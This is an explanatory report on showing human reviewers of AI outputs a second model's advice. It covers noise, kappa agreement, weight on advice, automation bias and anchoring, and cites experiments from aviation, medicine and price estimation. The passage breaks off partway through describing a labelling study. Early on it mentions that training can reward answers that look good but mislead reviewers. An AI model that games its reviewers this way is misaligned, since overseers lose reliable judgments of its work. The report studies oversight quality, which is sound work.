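# Model advice for human reviewers of AI outputs: consistency, automation bias and anchoring

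## Reviewers of AI outputs, model advice and the measurement of agreement

Companies that build AI systems pay people to grade, label and check what the systems produce. Researchers call them raters or annotators. This report uses *reviewers* for all of them, from a crowd worker choosing between two chatbot answers to a pharmacist looking for errors in medical advice. Reviewers are slow and often disagree with one another, so some developers show them the opinion of a second AI system, the *adviser*, while they work. This report calls that opinion *model advice*.

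Developers use reviewers' judgments throughout the life of a model. During training, reviewers pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked (the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Before release, reviewers' scores help the developer decide whether a new model improves on the old one. After release, reviewers check samples of the model's answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that when reviewers cannot judge reliably, training may reward answers that look good but are misleading. They expect checking to get harder as models take on harder tasks.

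### Bias and noise

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot gives a fluent answer with a serious mistake in it. Five reviewers score the answer for accuracy from 0 to 10 and give it 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. If the developer had hired only one of them, the answer could count as a failure or a success depending on which one it hired. A training run would use the score of whichever reviewer was assigned the answer. If answers that score below 5 go to a specialist for a second look, only one of the five reviewers would send this one on.

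Suppose also that a panel of pharmacists has studied the answer carefully and agreed on a score of 4. This score is the *reference label*, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they measure accuracy. The reviewers' errors are then −1, +1, +2, +3 and +5. The average error is +2, so the group is too generous by two points. A shared error in one direction is called *bias*. The reviewers' scores also vary around their own average of 6, and unwanted variation of this kind is called *noise*. Its size is the square root of the mean squared distance from that average. Here the mean squared distance is 4, so the noise is 2.

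Bias and noise together make up the total error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In the example, the squared errors are 1, 1, 4, 9 and 25. Their mean is 8, which equals 2² + 2². The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent most of his career studying bias, said in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the equation is "completely trivial" but extremely important, because noise and bias count equally in it. He suspected that noise is often the larger of the two.

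An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer. It gives the same case to several interchangeable employees and looks at how much their judgments vary, which Kahneman called a noise audit. At one insurer, executives expected their underwriters' figures to vary by about 10 percent, but they varied by about 55 percent. Measuring bias requires a reference label, which takes expert time to produce and for some questions does not exist. *Agreement*, meaning how close different reviewers' judgments of the same item are, is therefore easier to report than bias, but it is easily mistaken for accuracy. If five reviewers all gave the painkiller answer an 8, they would agree perfectly, but their mean squared error would be 16, double that of the five who disagreed.

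The word "unwanted" in the definition also matters, because not all disagreement is a problem. Kahneman did not want all film reviewers to be identical, and when a developer asks which of two consoling replies people prefer, their disagreement may reflect real differences in taste. But when reviewers disagree about whether the painkiller answer contains a dangerous mistake, some of them are wrong.

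### Measuring agreement

For numerical scores, the simplest measure of disagreement is distance from the group's average. The five reviewers' scores are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points from their average of 6, so the mean distance is 1.6 points. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) used this measure in an experiment on apartment prices, comparing the distances before and after people reviewed their estimates. One person's judgments can also be noisy. The same paper cites a finding that individual pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy on different occasions correlated at only 0.61.

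Labels such as "accurate" and "inaccurate" have no average, so researchers count matches. Say two reviewers label the same 100 chatbot answers. Both choose "accurate" for 70 answers and "inaccurate" for 10, and they split on the other 20, with each the lone "accurate" vote on 10 of them. Their percentage agreement is 80%. But each of them used "accurate" 80 times in 100. Had they handed out labels at that rate without reading anything, they would both have said "accurate" on 64% of items and "inaccurate" on 4%, and so matched on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got beyond this:

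kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) follows a common convention that counts 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales and counts 6 against 7 as a smaller disagreement than 3 against 9. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two reviewers.

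Reviewers of chatbots often fall short of "moderate" agreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. Kappas were lower in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, when its three raters judged which reply was better. Two pairs of raters agreed about 62% of the time, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.23, and the third pair agreed 49.1% of the time, with a kappa of −0.02.

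Experts also disagree, and how much they disagree depends a good deal on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts who graded emotional support from chatbots reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far a reply soothes the user, but only 0.40 on how far it endorses the user's position. Sometimes reviewers disagree because they interpret the scoring guide differently. This was largely why annotators' scores differed in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), where five annotators judged whether 30 outputs had kept to their proper scope. One marked a single output as below target and another marked 13.

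Kappa can also mislead. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels but had a kappa of 0.067. The right label for nearly every item was "correct", so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. The same will happen wherever reviewers check a system that is usually right, which is a good reason to report both percent agreement and kappa.

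### The standard advice experiment

Most of what psychologists know about advice comes from one design, the judge–advisor system. A person makes a first estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), students estimated the distances between European capitals and saw earlier participants' estimates. The adviser can also be an algorithm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and 20 of them used this sequence.

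The design yields a measure of influence, the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The reviewer who gave the painkiller answer a 9 lowers it to 7 after seeing the adviser's score of 4. The weight is (7 − 9) / (4 − 9), or 0.4, which means the reviewer moved 40% of the way to the adviser's score. Someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it outright has a weight of 1. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula would divide by zero. A mean weight of 0.4 can come from a group where everyone moves 40% of the way, or from one where four people in ten copy the adviser and the rest ignore the advice.

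People generally give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, covering 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

These weights probably understate the influence of advice, because people carry over what they learn from it to later items. In the distance experiment, people with advice ended up with errors 28 percentage points smaller than people without it. Only about 5 of those points came from moving toward the advice on the current item. The rest came from their first estimates, which had improved as they saw more advice. Biased advice can also make first judgments worse. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), people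 diagnosed fictitious patients with help from an adviser that predicted dengue fever too often, and over the trials they chose dengue increasingly often even before they saw the advice. So after the first few items, a "first estimate" is no longer quite independent of the adviser.

### Automation bias and anchoring

The weight on advice measures how far a person moved toward the advice, but not why. One good reason to move is that the advice may contain information the person lacked. Research on human error has concentrated on two worse reasons, automation bias and anchoring.

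*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. Suppose the adviser highlights suspected errors in the painkiller answer. If it highlights a correct dosage and the reviewer takes off points for it, the reviewer makes an error of commission. If it leaves the dangerous claim about blood-pressure tablets unmarked and the reviewer therefore misses it, the reviewer makes an error of omission. In both cases the reviewer has let the machine do some of the checking, usually because they believe the machine is good at it. Raees and Papangelis list that belief among the causes of excessive reliance on AI.

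*Anchoring* is the shift of a judgment toward a value seen beforehand, even when that value is uninformative. A reviewer who sees an 8 on the screen and then gives a higher score than she otherwise would have has anchored on the 8. This can happen even if she knows that the 8 is a random placeholder. Automation bias ordinarily depends on trust in the source, but anchoring does not. An experimenter can therefore separate the two by showing some reviewers a number from an AI system and others the same number labeled "random". Any shift toward the number in the second group is anchoring. A warning that the adviser makes mistakes may reduce trust, but there is less reason to expect it to reduce anchoring.

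Following advice on purpose is different from both. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank's adviser but decides, on reflection, that the advice is the best option available. They treat reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, and say either can occur without the other.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

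*Over-reliance* means doing worse with advice than without it on items where the adviser is wrong. *Under-reliance* means failing to use advice that is right. Many studies use a looser definition of the first and count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. This blames the adviser for too much, since some of those reviewers would have made the same mistake alone. Jain and colleagues avoid the difficulty by comparing reviewers who had advice with others who did not. Schemmer and colleagues use the first answer instead, and look only at cases where the person and the adviser disagreed and one of them was right:

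| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the adviser |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

*Relative AI reliance* is calculated over cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and is the share in which the person's final answer is right. *Relative self-reliance* is calculated over cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and is the share in which the person keeps the right answer. An ideal reviewer would score 1 on both.

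Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance should be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with an adviser that was wrong on half the items by design. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which they read as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%. So when people's first answer differed from the adviser's, they switched about 30% of the time if the adviser was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer and barely distinguished good advice from bad. When the adviser also highlighted the words behind its verdict, they switched 39% of the time if it was right and 31% if it was wrong, a modest improvement.

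The dengue experiment shows the same problem more clearly. With an adviser trained on balanced data, relative self-reliance averaged 0.58 and relative AI reliance 0.55. With the dengue-prone adviser, self-reliance rose to 0.75 and AI reliance fell to 0.12. People had become suspicious of the adviser's good advice as well as its bad, although the self-reliance score alone would suggest healthy scepticism.

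### The forms of advice

So far the adviser has mostly supplied a *verdict*, advice that states the answer, such as "accurate" or "7 out of 10", but it can supply other kinds of advice too. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking adviser whose output had separate layers that they could show to reviewers or hide: web search results, verbatim quotations from the pages it found, reasoning about each factual claim, a verdict, and a confidence score such as "low (65%)". In a debate version, reviewers saw two cases for opposite verdicts. Search results and quotations with no conclusion attached are *evidence-only advice*. Other advisers write critiques, or mark suspected errors before the reviewer starts, which is a kind of *pre-annotation*. An adviser can also steer people by choosing which of their judgments they should look at again, as in one condition of the apartment experiment.

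People use these forms of advice differently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who trusted the AI system more were more likely to follow its recommendations (a correlation of 0.43). They also made somewhat more use of its explanations and less of the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust may therefore lead people to check the evidence, so the link between lower trust and greater use of evidence doesn't prove that evidence makes people warier. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

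Evidence-only advice is also harder to study. It contains no number for reviewers to move toward, so researchers cannot calculate the weight on advice and have to compare reviewers who saw the evidence with reviewers who worked alone. They also have to decide how to classify the adviser as right or wrong on each item. Jain and colleagues used the adviser's overall verdict, even in the conditions where reviewers never saw it. As they acknowledge, an adviser can find sound evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so the study may count an adviser as wrong on an item where its evidence helped a reviewer who saw only the evidence.

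## The case that advice makes judgments more accurate and more alike

People who favour showing reviewers a model's opinion begin with how much noise there is in human judgment. Kahneman set out the evidence in *Noise* (2021), written with the strategy expert Olivier Sibony and the law professor Cass Sunstein. The insurer whose underwriters differed by about 55 percent is one of their examples. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony described an investment firm that asked all its analysts to value the same company from the same accounts. Any two analysts' valuations differed by 44 percent on average, although the analysts were supposed to be using the same methods. Sibony also said that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating reflects the employee's performance, and that the rest depends on things like who does the rating and what mood they are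 in that day.

Organisations rarely know they have this problem. The insurer's executives were typical in expecting so little variation. In a survey of 828 executives from many industries, quoted in Econlib's review of the book, the median guess was also 10%. Experience may make the problem harder to see. Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology (2022) that experienced people grow more confident even when nobody ever tells them whether they were right. For example, an underwriter might notice that she priced a similar case the same way last year and take this as a sign that she is good at pricing.

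Averaging over many judgments often doesn't remove the harm done by noise. If one reviewer passes a dangerous chatbot answer and another fails a harmless one, the model's average score may be about right, but the developer has still trained the model on two wrong judgments.

A developer could try to reduce noise without an adviser by measuring how harsh each reviewer is on average and correcting for it. This would deal with what Kahneman and his co-authors call level noise. But according to the passages Econlib quotes, they think most noise is pattern noise, which comes from judges responding differently to particular cases. One reviewer might be strict about missing warnings and relaxed about wrong doses, while a colleague is the reverse. They could have the same average and still disagree about almost every answer. An adviser that comments on each answer separately can at least address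 this kind of disagreement.

### From noise-free algorithms to advice

Kahneman's main argument for algorithms is that they give the same answer when they get the same problem twice. He added in the 2022 interview that a bias is much easier to correct in an algorithm than in human judgment, and easier to see because there is no noise to hide it. He accepted that algorithms learn biases from people. If a police force measures crime by counting arrests, and the arrests are racially biased, an algorithm that predicts crime from those figures will also be racially biased. Sibony's answer is that organisations should make sure their algorithms are unbiased, rather than give up on algorithms altogether.

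This argument applies less well to language models than to formulas because many models' outputs are partly random. The same model might score an answer 4 on one run and 6 on the next. A developer can get around this by generating one assessment per answer and showing it to every reviewer.

A bigger gap in the argument is that it supports replacing people with algorithms more than it supports advising them. When people still make the judgments, Kahneman and Sibony recommend keeping those judgments independent by asking several people separately and averaging their answers. Showing everyone the same advice gives up some of that independence, but the example of the painkiller answer shows why this might be worth doing.

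Suppose the five reviewers all see an adviser's score of 4, which is also the pharmacists' score, and each moves 40% of the way toward it. Their scores of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 become 3.4, 4.6, 5.2, 5.8 and 7. The bias and the noise each fall from 2 to 1.2, and the mean squared error drops from 8 to 2.88. Averaging the five original scores would give 6, which removes the noise but leaves all of the bias, for a squared error of 4, and the developer would have to pay five people to grade one answer. So a single reviewer with good advice does better, on average, than five reviewers without it. If the advice had been wrong, the noise would have shrunk by just as much, but the bias could have grown.

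### The apartment experiment

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. They asked 643 people with no special training in valuing property to estimate the prices of 30 apartments in New York. Each person then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. In the simplest, people went back over their estimates one at a time without help. In another, they also saw the price predicted by a linear model, a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

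People who saw the model's advice changed 67% of their estimates. Those who reviewed their estimates without it changed 29%, so some people will revise an answer simply because they are asked to look again. With the advice, estimates came on average about $104,900 closer to the true price and about $122,200 closer to the group's mean.

In these results, people's judgments became more accurate and more alike. Agreement increased somewhat more than accuracy, which is unsurprising when everyone moves toward the same figure.

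The experiment also tested a less direct kind of help, in which an algorithm chose pairs of apartments for people to compare again, without giving a price or any hint about which estimate was wrong. For example, someone might value a small apartment at $900,000 and, twenty apartments later, a larger one on the same street at $700,000. Each figure might look reasonable by itself, but when the person compares the two, at least one probably needs to change, and they have to work out which.

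This method also worked better than reviewing estimates one at a time. People changed more of their estimates and ended up closer to the true prices and to one another, though the gains were smaller than with the model's advice. Comparisons may help because, as Sibony said when discussing rating scales, relative judgments tend to be less noisy than absolute ones. In his example, two managers may mean different things by a "four" for relationship skills, but if they know both Julia and Claudia, they will probably agree on which is better.

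The paired method is attractive to developers of AI systems because it doesn't require true answers. A linear model can predict new prices only after someone fits it to known ones, and many questions about chatbot answers have no equivalent of a sale price. A developer could still show a reviewer two similar answers that she scored 8 and 5, and ask whether she meant to treat them differently. She would have no number from the adviser to copy, but she might infer from the question that one of her scores was wrong, so the algorithm's choice of pairs would matter.

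### When the result should carry over

Several conditions in the apartment experiment made the advice more likely to help. The model was accurate, which the researchers could check because they knew the true prices. The participants were lay people, who had more to learn from a model than a professional valuer might. They had also all written down their own estimates before seeing the model's, so they had something to weigh the advice against.

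The adviser's accuracy is the most obviously important of these conditions. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved to the right. Their estimates improved when they worked with an accurate algorithm and became biased when they worked with a biased one.

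Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also ran a pilot with a much weaker adviser, in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The adviser was right 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Its advice did not reliably bring people's predictions closer together.

The pilot suggests that a shared adviser won't always produce agreement. People have to follow the advice first, and in this area they may not follow it much. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. The form of the answer may matter too. Someone estimating a price can move 40% of the way toward the adviser's estimate, but someone predicting whether a defendant will reoffend can only keep or reverse their prediction. Reviewers who label chatbot answers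 "accurate" or "inaccurate" have the same two options.

The pilot changed the task and the quality of the advice together, so we can't tell which caused the difference. Still, its results are a good reason for developers to measure how often an adviser is right before expecting it to make reviewers agree.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that a tool for reducing inconsistency could also silence minority views. The painkiller example shows how this could hurt accuracy. The reviewer who gave the answer a 3 was the harshest of the five, three points below the group's average but only one point away from the pharmacists' score. Pressure to conform would have pushed this reviewer toward a less accurate score. Such pressure could also hide real differences of taste.

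*When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) raises a more theoretical objection. It uses a computer simulation of people who make decisions with advice, and concludes that noise-free advice from an algorithm is not generally desirable. It also questions noise audits, because the variation across the simulated population came from changing circumstances rather than from noise in the human advice. If real organisations work like that, a manager who finds a large spread of judgments can't assume that noisy individuals caused it. The simulation had no human participants, so it shows that Kahneman's argument can fail under some assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold among people who grade AI outputs.

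### Whether people listen to algorithms

Advice can't help people who ignore it. Kahneman said in the 2022 interview that people are "strongly biased against algorithms" and would prefer, other things being equal, to have a human make a diagnosis or pass a sentence. If reviewers felt this way about an AI adviser, they might be better off with advice from another person.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite among lay people. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw some advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came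 from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

The researchers then moved to questions where they thought algorithms might seem less suitable:

| What people estimated | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the next pop chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

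Even in judgments about romantic attraction, participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to advice from people. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that advice from people would get 14 percentage points more weight than advice from an algorithm.

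Part of the disagreement with earlier research seems to come from what people compare the algorithm with. In another experiment, people chose whose estimate would decide their bonus. An algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, but by only 66% when it was their own. In studies where people choose between an algorithm and themselves, what looks like dislike of algorithms may therefore be ordinary self-confidence.

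Earlier experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after they saw it make mistakes, but Logg's participants never found out how well the algorithm had done. Many reviewers of AI outputs may not learn how accurate the model's advice is either, because a developer often has no reference label to show them.

People could still have gained more from the advice. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one of them, picked at random. To be accurate, participants should have given the single person's estimate a weight of about 0.5 and more or less adopted the algorithm's. They actually gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. So they preferred the algorithm, but fell further short of the ideal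 weight with it than with the person. National security professionals used the algorithm's advice even less than lay people did.

### Harder tasks and worse advice

Labeling advice as an algorithm's has more effect when the task is hard. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which about 1,500 people in total counted the crowd in a photograph. The researchers told them the advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, the advice was always the true number. People gave it about 11 percentage points more weight when it carried the algorithm label, and the gap was 3.6 points wider for difficult photographs.

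In the second experiment, each person saw both kinds of advice. They still relied more on the algorithm overall, but this came entirely from the difficult photographs, and there was no clear difference on the easy ones. This is encouraging for using model advice in grading, since reviewers most need help with the answers they find hardest to judge. It also means that they rely more on the advice when it is harder for them to check.

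In the third experiment, half of the advice was a number twice as large as the true one. People gave this bad advice less weight than the correct advice, even though nobody told them which was which. The weight fell by 11 percentage points when the bad advice came from the crowd, and by more than 14 points when it came from the algorithm. People evidently noticed some of the errors and reacted more strongly to the algorithm's, but even the larger drop was modest given the size of the errors.

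In the first experiment, people also became more confident in their own first guesses and spent less time on each photograph as they received more advice from the algorithm. This might mean that they were learning the task, or that they were trying less hard because they knew help was coming.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that the preference for algorithms depends on the question. According to MIT Sloan's (2025) summary of a meta-analysis covering more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't require considering personal circumstances. For example, they tend to prefer an AI's estimate of a product's future sales or of the period in which an artist made a painting. Checking a chatbot's answer for factual errors seems to be this kind of task, but judging whether the answer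 would comfort a particular grieving person probably isn't.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found that, on average, consumers were slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers design their studies. Their figure covers consumers' responses to AI in general, so it doesn't directly contradict the weights that Logg and colleagues measured.

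*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replotted data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) and found that people revised their beliefs in much the same way whether the advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. People can think highly of an AI adviser without doing what it suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, after discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person, or with nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. There is no correct amount to give to charity, though, so they had less reason to defer to an adviser than they would on a question of fact.

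The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of the apartment study. Its 69 participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation from an "enterprise" AI, a "personal" AI or both, and then gave a final forecast. When they saw only the enterprise AI's recommendation, they moved 38% of the way toward it, which is almost exactly the weight that Logg's participants gave an algorithm's predictions about songs and dates. Final forecasts were more accurate than first ones, on average, in every block of the experiment. When participants saw both recommendations, they still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

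## The case that advice brings in automation bias and anchoring

A reviewer's main job is to catch an AI system's mistakes. Critics of model advice worry that she will catch fewer of them after seeing advice from a second AI system, and that the second system's own mistakes will enter the data with a human's approval. These critics can accept nearly all of the evidence in favour of advice, since most of the experiments that found a gain used good advice.

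### The flight simulator experiment

The classic evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, in which 80 students flew a simulated plane. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, the students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

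Each student faced 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to flag six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unflagged events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on their screen. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

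General carelessness is unlikely to explain this, since the unaided students noticed nearly everything. The students didn't overrate the aid either. On average they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions.

In a second experiment, Skitka looked for ways to reduce these errors. Some of the 144 students worked in pairs, some were told they must check every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of this made a reliable difference. Only training that explained automation bias helped, cutting the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. The training didn't help students notice events the aid had missed. If the same holds for grading chatbot answers, a developer can't count on a second reviewer or an on-screen reminder to ensure that the adviser's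 mistakes are caught.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then said in a questionnaire that such a warning wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

### The wheel of fortune

The students in the simulator had some reason to rely on the aid, but Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, found that a number can influence people even when they have no reason to rely on it. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who saw it stop at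 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, so the wheel shifted answers by about 36% of the gap between the starting numbers. That is close to the weights of 0.37 to 0.45 that Logg's participants gave an algorithm's advice. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Logg's participants wrote down their own estimates first and the people watching the wheel did not. Still, some of what looks like sensible use of advice may be anchoring that any number would have caused.

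Anchoring also occurs when nobody supplies a number. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median answer of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward, but not by nearly enough.

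A reviewer might do something similar with a score. Suppose the adviser gives the painkiller answer an 8. The reviewer starts from 8, takes off a point for vagueness and another for a missing warning, and settles on 6. Without the adviser's score, the same two problems might have led her to a 4.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical decisions are closer to reviewers' work than wheel-of-fortune experiments are. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) systematically reviewed research on software that advises clinicians, along with studies from other fields such as aviation. The clearest sign of automation bias is a clinician changing a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies that recorded it.

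These percentages are small partly because they cover all cases, including those where the clinician was wrong to begin with. In one of the four studies, clinicians had the right answer in 29% of cases before using the system and 50% afterwards. But they went from right to wrong in 7% of cases, which is about a quarter of those they had originally got right.

None of the four had a control group, and some clinicians might have changed their minds without any advice. Goddard therefore pooled four other studies that compared clinicians who saw wrong advice with clinicians who saw none. Three were about reading electrocardiograms and one about spotting errors in drug orders. Clinicians made the error in 231 of 427 decisions with the wrong advice (54%) and in 172 of 407 without it (42%). The wrong advice raised the risk of error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

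Many of these errors would evidently have happened without the advice. The same was true in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised study. Physicians' first diagnosis matched the AI system's wrong suggestion 56.9% of the time when they could see it and 40.4% of the time when they could not. The difference of about 16 percentage points was not statistically significant.

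Some studies find much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggested category was wrong. Goddard's review also suggests that the size of the effect depends on factors such as how difficult the task is, how prominently the screen displays the advice, and whether people feel accountable for the decision.

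### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that people want to save effort. Checking whether a painkiller interacts with blood-pressure tablets might take a reviewer five minutes, and reading the adviser's verdict takes a second. If the adviser is usually right, skipping the check usually does no harm, and when it does, the reviewer may never find out. Skitka and her colleagues also compared the computer to a teammate. People clap less loudly in a group than alone, and they may put less effort into checking when a machine shares the job.

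Another explanation is that the reviewer defers to a source that seems superior. She does check the advice and finds a leaflet that contradicts it, but she decides that she must have misunderstood the leaflet, because the adviser seems to know more about medicine than she does.

A reviewer may also stop searching too early. Suppose the adviser marks a wrong dosage in the painkiller answer. The reviewer looks it up, confirms the mistake, and moves on to the next answer without noticing a more serious error, the dangerous claim two sentences later. This can happen even when the advice is correct and the reviewer works hard.

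The last explanation is insufficient adjustment from a starting value, as with the wheel.

These explanations make different predictions, so an experimenter can try to separate them:

| Explanation | What an experimenter would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Saving effort | Reviewers rarely open the evidence, and make fewer errors when it is already in front of them |
| Deference | Reviewers read the contrary evidence and follow the advice anyway, but do so less when the source seems less expert |
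| Stopping the search | Reviewers miss more unmarked errors when the adviser has correctly marked another one |
| Insufficient adjustment | Reviewers' scores move toward a number that they know is random |

Skitka tested whether people fail to check a computer's advice or check it and still defer to it. She asked 70 students to imagine they were flying a plane. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told the students how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would turn off, varying the reliability figures over 18 choices. If people defer to computers, the students should have favoured the computer overall. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. They generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor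 also gave averages close to zero.

Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and trusted the computer more. This is encouraging, because it is easier for a developer to make evidence more visible than to change whom people trust. But the scenarios removed most of what makes checking hard, since the students had nothing else to do and knew exactly how reliable each source was. Reviewers of chatbot answers seldom know how reliable their adviser is.

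Deference probably plays some part too. Logg's participants gave the same number more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, which saving effort alone doesn't explain. If reviewers anchor on the advice, showing them the evidence may not be enough, because they can read all of it and still start from the adviser's 8.

### The subjective labelling experiment

The studies so far involved gauges, percentages and diagnoses, and most predate modern language models. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on a task much closer to reviewers' work. Crowd workers labeled excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could give each excerpt one or more of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal", or none.

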